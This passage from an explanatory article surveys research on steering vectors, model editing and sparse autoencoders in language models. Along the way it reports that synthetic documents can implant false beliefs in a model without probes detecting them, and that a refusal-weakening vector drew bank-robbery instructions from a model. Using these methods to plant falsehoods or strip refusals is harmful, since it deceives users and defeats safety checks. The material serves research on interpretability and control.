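A model that had really learned that the Space Needle is in Paris would also give different travel directions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of generalisation with 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false, and had another model argue with it.

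AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often changed one aspect of a claim without producing a consistent set of beliefs. The comparison may be a little unfair, because AlphaEdit works on single-sentence facts and the team had to break a story of several paragraphs into separate statements.

The method that worked best was to fine-tune the model on documents that treat the false claim as true, without locating the fact in the network. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 such documents, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model usually applied the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. In a smaller model, probes trained to pick out implanted falsehoods could not distinguish the most plausible ones from true statements. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge.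 A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

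## How well can steering vectors control a model whose mechanism is unknown?

The method that worked best for Slocum and colleagues implanted a false belief without anyone knowing where the model stored it. Steering vectors change activations directly, but they also work without anyone understanding the mechanism. In the maze study, researchers made steering vectors from a single pair of mazes. For language models, researchers usually average over many examples.

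### Making a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to be more polite. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of prompts, one that brings out politeness and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both sets and save the residual stream at one layer and one position, such as the last token.
3. Average the saved activations in each set, and subtract the second average from the first.
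4. Add the result, multiplied by a strength *α*, at the same layer while the model writes its replies.

If *h* stands for the activations at that layer, the steering vector is:

*v = (average h over polite prompts) − (average h over other prompts)*

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Three polite prompts give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which average (4, 2). Three other prompts give (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). If a new prompt gives (1, 0), steering with *α* = 1 moves it to (4, 1), close to the activations for the polite prompts. Steering with *α* = 3 moves it to (10, 3), far from the activations for either set, and the later layers may turn that into nonsense.

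The developer needs access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have if a company offers the model only through a website. The two sets of prompts should differ only in politeness, because *v* contains everything that differs between them on average. If the polite prompts are longer, *v* will partly represent length. Adding *v* must also have roughly the same effect on every input. But the developer doesn't need to know how earlier layers produce these activations or how later layers turn the change into polite words.

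Turner and colleagues popularised the idea in 2023 with vectors made from a single pair of prompts. Rimsky and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages over many pairs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes each pair as one multiple-choice question with two different answers, and takes the activations from the position of the answer. Tan and colleagues shuffled which letter went with the behaviour so that the vector would not just capture the difference between "A" and "B". Researchers have since added more elaborate ways to extract a vector, but *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) still includes the simple difference of averages among its methods.

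### Steering towards 512 concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested steering on a much wider range of concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. They used 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, kinds of expert, famous people to imitate, and fondness for particular places. Examples include fear of buttons and a preference for Kuala Lumpur, according to MIT News in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

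The team extracted its vectors with recursive feature machines, an algorithm that several of the same researchers had developed earlier. It first trains a predictor *f* to tell from the activations whether a prompt contains the concept. At each example it then calculates the gradient ∇*f*, the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the prediction fastest. It combines these gradients into a matrix:

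*M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ over the examples*

The algorithm refits the predictor with more weight on the directions that mattered, then repeats. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final *M*, the direction along which the prediction changes most. The team computed a separate vector for each layer and added the vectors at nearly all layers.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one graphics processor. For the concept "conspiracy theorist", the team used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 others. The team tested models including Llama and DeepSeek, and the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The team could not test closed models such as Claude.

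Some of these vectors changed more than tone. In the first version of the study, Beaglehole and colleagues asked a model to repeat a Python program and steered it towards JavaScript. They checked 15 of the translations that another model had given full marks. Fourteen ran and passed at least five tests, and the other did too after they deleted an extra bracket. Vectors made from a difference of averages did worse on this task, but about as well at steering between human languages.

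When the team asked about the American football player Cam Newton and added another vector, this one for Isaac Newton, the model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician. But it gave his birth year as 1646, while the unsteered model correctly gave 1643 for Isaac Newton.

Beaglehole and colleagues say that nobody knows why a direction that detects a concept should also steer a model towards it. English and Chinese sentences, for example, might form two long, narrow clouds of points lying side by side. The direction straight across the gap would separate the languages. But an English sentence's translation could lie far along the Chinese cloud, so a step straight across could lead to the wrong sentence. In practice, steering along the direction that separates two languages often works for translation, but the team had no theory that would have predicted this.

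### One choice that decides whether steering works

Whether a steering vector works can depend on a seemingly trivial detail, such as which token's activations it is computed from. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) repeated the test of 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which announce the model's reply: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the prompts and the algorithm the same and changed only which of these tokens they took the activations from. The table shows the share of concepts they could steer towards.

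| Class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Line break | "assistant" | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 12.1% | 9.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 77.9% |
| Famous people | 46.4% | 62.5% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 13.5% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 26.6% | 78.2% |

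Steering this model at the opening marker works for three quarters of the fears, but steering it at the closing marker, as Beaglehole and colleagues had done, fails for most of them. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable direction for a concept.

The last column comes from a rule that uses a little knowledge of the mechanism. In one set of prompts, an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" comes before the question. Attention heads carry information from that instruction to later tokens, so at each layer Davarmanesh and colleagues chose whichever of the four tokens attended most to the instruction. They then used the amount of attention to estimate how strongly each prompt had activated the concept, instead of labelling each prompt as with or without it. This raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and adding a similar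 rule for choosing layers raised it to about 95 per cent.

So knowing roughly where the information was let the researchers steer towards nearly twice as many concepts. They still couldn't explain how later layers used the vector. Steering also counted as a success if the answers merely expressed the concept, which is the lowest grade of control.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average may fail on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards the answer that showed the behaviour:

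*lean = score of the answer with the behaviour − score of the other answer*

If steering raises the lean from −1 to 0.5, the effect is 1.5. In several of the sets, almost half the inputs had a negative effect, so steering pushed the model away from the behaviour. Part of the variation came from whether the intended answer was labelled A or B. For instance, the model was easier to steer with B as the intended answer on questions about accepting correction, and with A on questions about knowing that it is a language model. Shuffling the letters in the training examples did not remove this bias.

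Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same when they tested the same Llama model on 36 sets of questions. Steering moved about a third of inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3 per cent in the best set to 50 per cent in the worst. This measure counts any shift, even a fall in the lean from 3.0 to 2.9 that would leave the model's answer unchanged, so steering probably made a smaller share of answers worse. Llama 2 is also an old, small model, and neither study tested free-form writing.

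Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The vectors still steered about equally well, and the same behaviours were hard to steer with all seven types of prompt.

Agreement among the individual training pairs did predict success. In the two-number example, subtracting each ordinary prompt from its polite counterpart gives (2, 0), (3, 2) and (4, 1). These all point in nearly the same direction as their average, (3, 1), with cosine similarities of about 0.95 or higher. The differences (9, −3), (−3, 5) and (3, 1) have the same average, but the second has a cosine similarity of −0.22 with it, so steering would move that prompt slightly in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with better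 agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Behaviours were also easier to steer when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Developers can easily check for this before they steer. They can then predict that a behaviour will be hard to control, but not which future prompts steering will fail on.

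Steering vectors also don't always transfer to new instructions. Tan and colleagues made vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under others that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Most vectors that worked in the original setting still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for developers, who usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

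### Strength, layers and side effects

Users also have to find the right strength for a steering vector. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* tried to make a Llama model bring up the Eiffel Tower, with sparse autoencoder features as the vectors. The best strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activations, but the range of usable strengths was so narrow that it was hard to find one value that worked for all prompts.

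A rule for choosing layers may not carry over between models. Researchers who steer small models often use the middle layers. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, tokens attended most consistently to the concept instruction in those layers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, this pattern was strongest in a small group of mostly early layers, and in the larger Qwen models it was strongest towards the end. Steering the small Llama worked best at all layers, while steering the large one worked about as well at half its layers as at all of them.

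Larger models can also counteract a vector. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama towards the topic of body positions while it answered a maths question. The model sometimes dropped the irrelevant topic and corrected its answer. The researchers found some features involved in this correction but not the full circuit, so they can't predict which vectors a model will resist.

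Ong and colleagues mostly measured small changes in style as side effects, but other side effects of steering affect safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that CAA vectors changed how often attackers could get past a model's refusals, and that this effect grew with model size. It also found that steered models refused more harmless requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that taking one shared direction out of the vectors removed most of the added vulnerability.

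Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, blame some of the lost general ability on adding the same vector at every token, regardless of which components produce the behaviour. They instead turn the vector into small, permanent edits to individual attention heads and neurons. Each component gets a score *g*, the cosine similarity between its average output and the steering vector, and the size of its edit is:

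*λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) ÷ c*

Here *t* is a threshold and *c* limits the size of the edits. With *t* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, a component with a score of 0.6 gets an edit of 0.5, one with −0.4 gets −0.25, and one with 0.1 is unchanged. The method therefore strengthens components that promote the behaviour, weakens those that suppress it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Sun and colleagues compared this with the best ordinary steering method at settings where both kept the same general performance. The edits did 17.2 per cent better on safety and 9.8 per cent better on truthfulness, and they shortened the model's reasoning by 12.2 per cent more. This is a better result for localisation than Hase and colleagues got with facts, though some of the gain may come from editing weights instead of activations. The scores show which components line up with the vector, but not what those components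 compute.

### Training as control without understanding

Steering is a small addition to a much larger kind of control that also requires no knowledge of the mechanism. During training, a program measures the model's error on some examples and calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect it. It then updates every parameter:

*new value = old value − step size × (change in error per unit change in the parameter)*

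If raising a parameter would increase the error, the training program lowers it slightly. The program repeats this for billions of parameters over a vast number of examples, and nobody has to know what any parameter does. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies or on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Fine-tuning and prompting are the methods widely used to make models follow instructions and respect human values (Wu, Arora and colleagues, *AxBench*, 2025).

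A steering vector mostly brings out what training has already put into a model, while training can add new abilities, such as writing JavaScript. The vector's advantages are that it needs few examples, leaves the parameters unchanged and can be switched off. It can also undo some effects of training. Beaglehole and colleagues weakened the concept of refusal in models that normally turn down harmful requests, and got instructions for robbing a bank. They didn't need to know how training had produced the refusals or how the vector removed them.

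With both methods, developers learn how far their control extends mainly by testing. A model that behaves well on a large sample of inputs will probably behave well on similar ones, but the sample doesn't show which inputs are similar enough. For example, researchers saw the maze-solving mouse's preference for the top-right corner only after they put the cheese elsewhere. Similarly, the vectors that Braun and colleagues tested helped on average, and only checking individual inputs showed that the model's behavior moved the wrong way on a third of them.

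Developers can forecast some effects of steering without knowing the model's mechanism. The agreement between training pairs helps predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, and Ong and colleagues predicted the direction of many side effects. But these forecasts rely on patterns found in models and prompts that researchers have already tested, and the patterns might not hold for new ones.

Knowing the mechanism can sometimes reveal a limit before anyone encounters it. Yona and colleagues, for example, used the mechanism to work out which inputs a filter for repeated words would miss.

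## Does successful steering show that the mechanism has been understood?

On Woodward's account, a steering vector that reliably changes how polite a model's output is provides a limited explanation of that behaviour. Researchers often call such a vector "the politeness direction", which suggests a much stronger claim, that the model itself uses this direction to control politeness. Hase and colleagues gave one reason to doubt such claims when they found that an edit can change a fact at almost any layer, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact. Successful steering may likewise be weak evidence of where the model represents politeness.

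### Random attention heads

In 2023, Li and others introduced inference-time intervention, which makes a language model more truthful by steering a few attention heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated it with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe to tell from the head's output whether an answer was true. They then picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steered each one with the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers.

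Other language models scored the steered answers for truthfulness and informativeness, since a model that always replies "I don't know" is truthful but useless. Steering the 16 chosen heads raised the combined score much more than steering 16 random heads did. Across 16 random sets of heads, steering often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

This is weaker evidence that the chosen heads are special than it seems, because the researchers used the same activations to pick the heads and to make the vectors. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, a vector made from the difference between the two averages is mostly noise and steers badly, but another vector might still work at that head.

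Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They used a fine-tuning method that takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the true one more likely relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit adds this to the residual stream:

*addition = (a · o) × Wb*

Here *o* is the list of outputs from all the heads in the layer, and *W* is the matrix that writes those outputs into the residual stream. The edit adds the vector *b* to the heads' outputs, and *a* determines how strongly *b* is added on each input. Training finds *a* and *b*. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch kept *b* at zero for all the others.

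With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on heads. Many of the random sets did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the unrestricted fine-tuning. None of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would match the unrestricted fine-tuning.

The single-head result is slightly less striking than it sounds because the restriction applied to *b* but not to *a*, so the strength of an edit at one head could still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. The study also covers only one behaviour in one small, old model. The heads chosen by probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model compares fixed answers instead of generating its own, so they may have some connection to knowledge stored in the model.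 But steering them successfully can't show that the model represents truthfulness there, because steering random heads works too.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even at a single layer, different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector without further assumptions.

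Suppose a layer has two activations, *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂), and the output depends on them only through the score *w* · *h*, with *w* = (2, 1). Steering with *v* = (1, 1) raises the score by 2 + 1 = 3. Now take *n* = (1, −2). Since *w* · *n* = 2 − 2 = 0, adding *n* changes nothing:

*w · (h + v + n) = w · h + w · v + w · n = w · h + 3*

The vector *v* + *n* = (2, −1) therefore steers exactly as well as *v*, and so does *v* + 3*n* = (4, −5), which is at slightly more than a right angle to *v*. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which of these vectors, if any, the model normally uses.

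A language model gives a score to every possible next token. A small push *αv* changes these scores by approximately *αJv*, where each row of the matrix *J* records how sensitive one token's score is to each activation. Adding any vector *n* with *Jn* = 0 to *v* leaves this approximate change the same.

The proof holds only to a first approximation, which may be inaccurate for large steering vectors, and effective ones are often large. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 activations per layer, so *J* could have enough independent rows that the only such *n* is zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that outputs vary in far fewer ways in practice than these numbers allow, but they did not measure *J*. The values of *J* also change from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

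They also argue from a case in which a layer's activations are rewritten in different coordinates and the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. The network behaves as before, but the steering vector has different numbers in it. This shows that the vector depends on the choice of coordinates, but it doesn't show that two vectors work equally well in the same unaltered network.

### Do the experiments confirm it?

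Venkatesh and Kurapath made vectors for formality, politeness and humour in two models, using the usual difference-of-averages method. They then added random components at right angles to each vector and compared the results on 100 new prompts. A program scored the text by counting words typical of the trait and measuring features such as sentence length.

They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a value below 0.2 negligible. With ten random components per trait, the average *d* was 0.08 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.10 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

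The random components alone also scored between 96 and 101 per cent as high as the original vector. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, under which a vector *n* with *Jn* = 0 should do nothing by itself. A random vector is unlikely to make text as formal as the formality vector does, so the scores were probably barely sensitive to the steering. In the experiments by Ong and colleagues, random vectors had almost no effect on behaviour.

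Braun and colleagues provide better evidence. Their vectors for the same behaviour steered about equally well even when they were almost at right angles to each other. Steering successfully towards a behaviour therefore does little to narrow down the direction, though the vectors may have differed in their other effects on what the model wrote.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four assumptions, any of which could make the vector unique apart from its scale:

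- **Independence.** The traits vary independently of one another, don't follow a normal distribution, and combine linearly in the activations. Statistical methods can then separate them.
- **Sparsity.** The true vector uses only a few of the activations, and researchers can observe its effect on enough different outputs.
- **Several environments.** Researchers see the same trait in settings where accidental correlations change but the trait's own effect doesn't.
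- **Consistency across layers.** The vectors at successive layers are related in a way that researchers know or can estimate.

The two-number example shows why it matters whether the assumption is true. Every vector (*b*₁, *b*₂) with 2*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 3 has the same effect. A common way to look for a sparse vector is to choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which here is (1.5, 0). That answer is unique, but it is wrong if the model uses (1, 1). Venkatesh and Kurapath left it to future work to test which assumptions hold in language models.

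### Edits that open an unused route

An edit can also work through a part of the network that plays no role in the behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers search for a single direction to patch. Distributed alignment search, one method for finding such a direction, trains it so that copying the value along it from one run into another changes the answer as intended.

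Imagine a layer with two activations, *x* and *y*, where the later layers read only *y*. Prompt A gives (2, 0) and prompt B gives (0, 0). The value of *x* distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, while *y* could change the output but is 0 for both. Copying A's whole state into B gives (2, 0), and the output stays the same. Now copy only the value along the diagonal direction *d* = (1, 1) ÷ √2. This value is 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.41, for A and 0 for B, so the patched state is:

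*(0, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1)*

The patch has changed *y* to 1, which changes the output. The diagonal direction seems to carry the difference between the prompts, but the patch took its information from *x* and affected the output through *y*, which the model wasn't using.

Misleading directions can easily arise in MLP layers because these layers have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of neuron activity cancel out when the layer writes its output. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a model that had to identify which of two people in a sentence was the indirect object. The direction seemed to carry the positions of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

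They also showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit like those ROME makes. Such an edit can activate an otherwise unused pathway through an MLP layer, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had found little evidence that the facts were stored.

Wu and others disputed this interpretation. The example can also be described as one where the layer does carry the information, in two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely as a general explanation, because it would mean that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contained such a pair of directions.

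### An edit that the model computes from

Shih and colleagues built a task to check whether a model uses an edited value. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. A state consists of two visible bits, which depend on the moves but not their order, and a hidden bit, which depends on both. The task had two versions, *Q*₈ and *D*₈, with different rules for updating the hidden bit.

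The researchers changed the hidden bit inside the network but left the written state alone. They added the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 directions, at the token for the current bit in layer 12. If the model computes from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the new value. After an edit from 1 to 0, a move that flips the bit should give 1, and a move that leaves it alone should give 0.

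The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases in *Q*₈ and 91 per cent in *D*₈. Random edits with the same number of directions did so in about 2 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained the same way reached 93 and 94 per cent.

An edit might produce these results by inserting the next answer directly, so Shih and colleagues tested for that too. When they kept the edited state the same and changed the upcoming move, the model's answers tended to change to match. They also copied in activations from a real example in which the same state had led to a different next bit. In *Q*₈, the model followed the current move 80 per cent of the time and the copied example's continuation 20 per cent of the time. In *D*₈, the split was 90 to 10.

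The edit's effects lasted when the model wrote its own list of states. In cases where the model had made no mistake before the edit, its final answer followed the edited state 72 per cent of the time in *Q*₈ and 85 per cent in *D*₈.

The effect of the edit depended on how the model had been trained. When the researchers made the same edit in the original Qwen model and in a version fine-tuned to give only the final state, the next bit matched the edited state no more often than chance. Yet a probe could read the current bit perfectly in all the versions, because the bit was written in the text.

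Shih and colleagues then looked for the route from the current bit to the next one. In *Q*₈, blocking a single attention link in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect. In *D*₈, blocking the most influential link removed only about a quarter, and blocking four together removed 69 per cent. The stored value occupied just one direction in *Q*₈ and two in *D*₈, out of 3,584 dimensions. A value can therefore be easy to find and edit even when many components use it.

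### Steering without writing to the register

The same study shows that similar steering results reveal little about the mechanism. Shih and colleagues call the directions that hold the bit a register. They also steered the *Q*₈ model with a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. The function vector produced the intended next bit in 64 per cent of new cases, compared with 80 per cent for the register edit. But only about 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the register, and the vector was about twice as large as the register edit. It therefore changed the answer mostly by some other means, at least in the layer where the researchers added it.

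They then tested function vectors on two more ordinary tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English words into Spanish in Llama. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". A function vector made from correct prompts could restore the right behaviour.

If the vector works by recreating the activation that a correct prompt produces, copying that activation into the same place should also work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the natural difference between the two prompts. The table shows how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer on 64 new prompts per task. A score of 1 is the effect of copying the natural activations at that layer and every later one, which gave the right answer on every prompt.

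| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Vector for a different task, at full strength | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, at full strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect, and neither did the natural activation. In Llama, only the past-tense vector had a clear effect in the intended direction. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so even the claim that Qwen's past-tense vector is specific to the past tense looks doubtful.

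Shih and colleagues tested whether the large push starts the right computation, which then continues by itself. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already turned the push into a lasting state of its own, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

These results don't rule out that the models represent the task somewhere. The researchers replaced the activation only at the last token of the prompt, so the relevant information could be at other positions or spread over several layers. They also studied only one task and one layer per model, which they picked because steering worked well there, so they can't say how often steering vectors need to be this large.

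### Moving a behaviour and representing a concept

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a way to state what such experiments show. They borrow a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished three types of question about causes. Applied to a chatbot's refusals, they are:

- **Association.** Can someone predict from these activations whether the model will refuse?
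- **Intervention.** Does changing these activations make refusals more or less common?
- **Counterfactual.** On this particular prompt, where the model gave harmful help, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Probing tests for an association, and steering tests the effect of an intervention. A successful steering vector shows that a direction can be used to change behaviour, which makes the vector what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. To show that the model represents a concept in that direction, we also need evidence that the direction corresponds to a variable the model uses when it computes its answer. A vector can change behaviour without meeting this condition, because it may mix several concepts, be one of many vectors that work, or exploit a shortcut.

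Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording with the evidence. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. For example, some researchers reported that a component "encodes" a concept or that they had found "the" circuit, when they had shown only that intervening on the component or circuit changed the output. The count depends on how strictly one reads such wording, and Joshi and colleagues accept that much of it is conventional in the field.

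Joshi and colleagues argue that the difference between the two claims matters even to a developer who only wants a vector that increases refusals, because success on one set of prompts doesn't show where the vector will stop working. If it relies on something that merely accompanies harmful requests in the test prompts, it may fail on a new kind of harmful request. This is a good reason to distinguish the claims, though a direction that the model uses could also fail on new prompts, for instance if other components compensate for the change.

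They suggest three kinds of evidence that would help show that the mechanism has been understood: the steering vector works in other settings, its effect is specific to a limited set of directions, and it combines properly with the model's other computations.

### Tests that support a mechanism

The easiest check is to compare the chosen site with random ones, but the comparison is fair only if researchers try to find an equally good edit at every site. The basketball experiment by Guo and colleagues came close to this, and it found that training random components was far less effective than training the fact-lookup layers. So random sites don't always work as well as they did for truthfulness. Passing this test shows that a site matters for the edit, but not what the site computes.

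Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the size of an edit's effect with what the network produces naturally. They do this by copying a whole state from one run into another, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the example with *x* and *y*, copying along the diagonal raises *y* by 1, copying along the perpendicular direction lowers *y* by 1, and copying the whole state leaves *y* unchanged. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest of the state has an opposite effect.

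Patching a trained direction often changes a model's output more than copying the whole state does. When a small Qwen model judged film reviews, patching a direction found by distributed alignment search moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire final state. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the natural effect, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. Directions trained in the usual way even had effects at some places inside the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. So a larger effect is poor evidence that someone has found a better representation of a concept.

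A successful edit of natural size is good evidence that the model uses information at the edited location. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places, and changing one may do little.

The most informative test is whether an edit has the right consequences. Shih and colleagues could apply this test strictly because they knew the rule for updating the hidden bit, and therefore what should happen after each move. Slocum and colleagues applied it more loosely to facts by checking whether a model used an implanted claim in related tasks.

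Such tests are easier to design when part of the mechanism is already known. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction, this time in the residual stream, that they believe does carry the positions of names in the indirect-object task. Because earlier researchers had worked out much of the circuit, Makelov and colleagues knew where the information should be and could check the direction's role with experiments on the model's internal steps as well as its final answer. For honesty or politeness, nobody has a comparable circuit or an exact rule for what changing the value should do.

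## Do components that people can interpret make better controls?

Researchers can make a steering vector from contrasting examples without knowing what the model computes with it. Many interpretability researchers instead break a model's activations into components that a person can describe, such as "mentions of coffee", and then strengthen or weaken one of them. If understanding helps with control, these components should steer better than vectors made without it. In most direct comparisons they have steered worse, and asking for the behaviour in the prompt has worked best. The components have been more useful for removing something unwanted and for checking whether another method of control has worked.

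### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

The most common source of such components is the sparse autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations *x* at one layer into a much longer list of feature activations *h*. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)*

*rebuilt x = W₂h + b₂*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W₂* is the vector for one feature, so the decoder adds up these vectors, each multiplied by the activation of its feature. In the standard version, training adjusts all the numbers to reduce:

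*loss = (size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)*

The second term penalises using many features at once. Suppose *x* is (3, 4) and three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild *x* exactly from the first two, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 5. The penalty is 7*λ* with two features and 5*λ* with one, so training favours the single feature.

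Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean. Afterwards, a language model reads passages in which a feature was active and writes a short description of it. To turn the feature up, researchers use its vector *v* as a steering vector:

*new x = x + α × m × v*

Here *m* sets the scale, often as the feature's highest recorded activation, and *α* is the strength. A negative *α* turns the feature down. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk". After Anthropic's researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest activation, the model suggested walking across the bridge.

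### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can make a model write about that concept. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and two in a 9-billion-parameter one. The concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

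For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

*score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

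| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

On the smaller model, prompting scored about 0.71, only slightly ahead of full fine-tuning, which was tried on just 20 concepts. On the larger model, prompting rose to 1.07, while most steering methods hardly improved. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept and trains it for detection and steering together. It was the only steering method that came close to prompting, and only on the smaller model.

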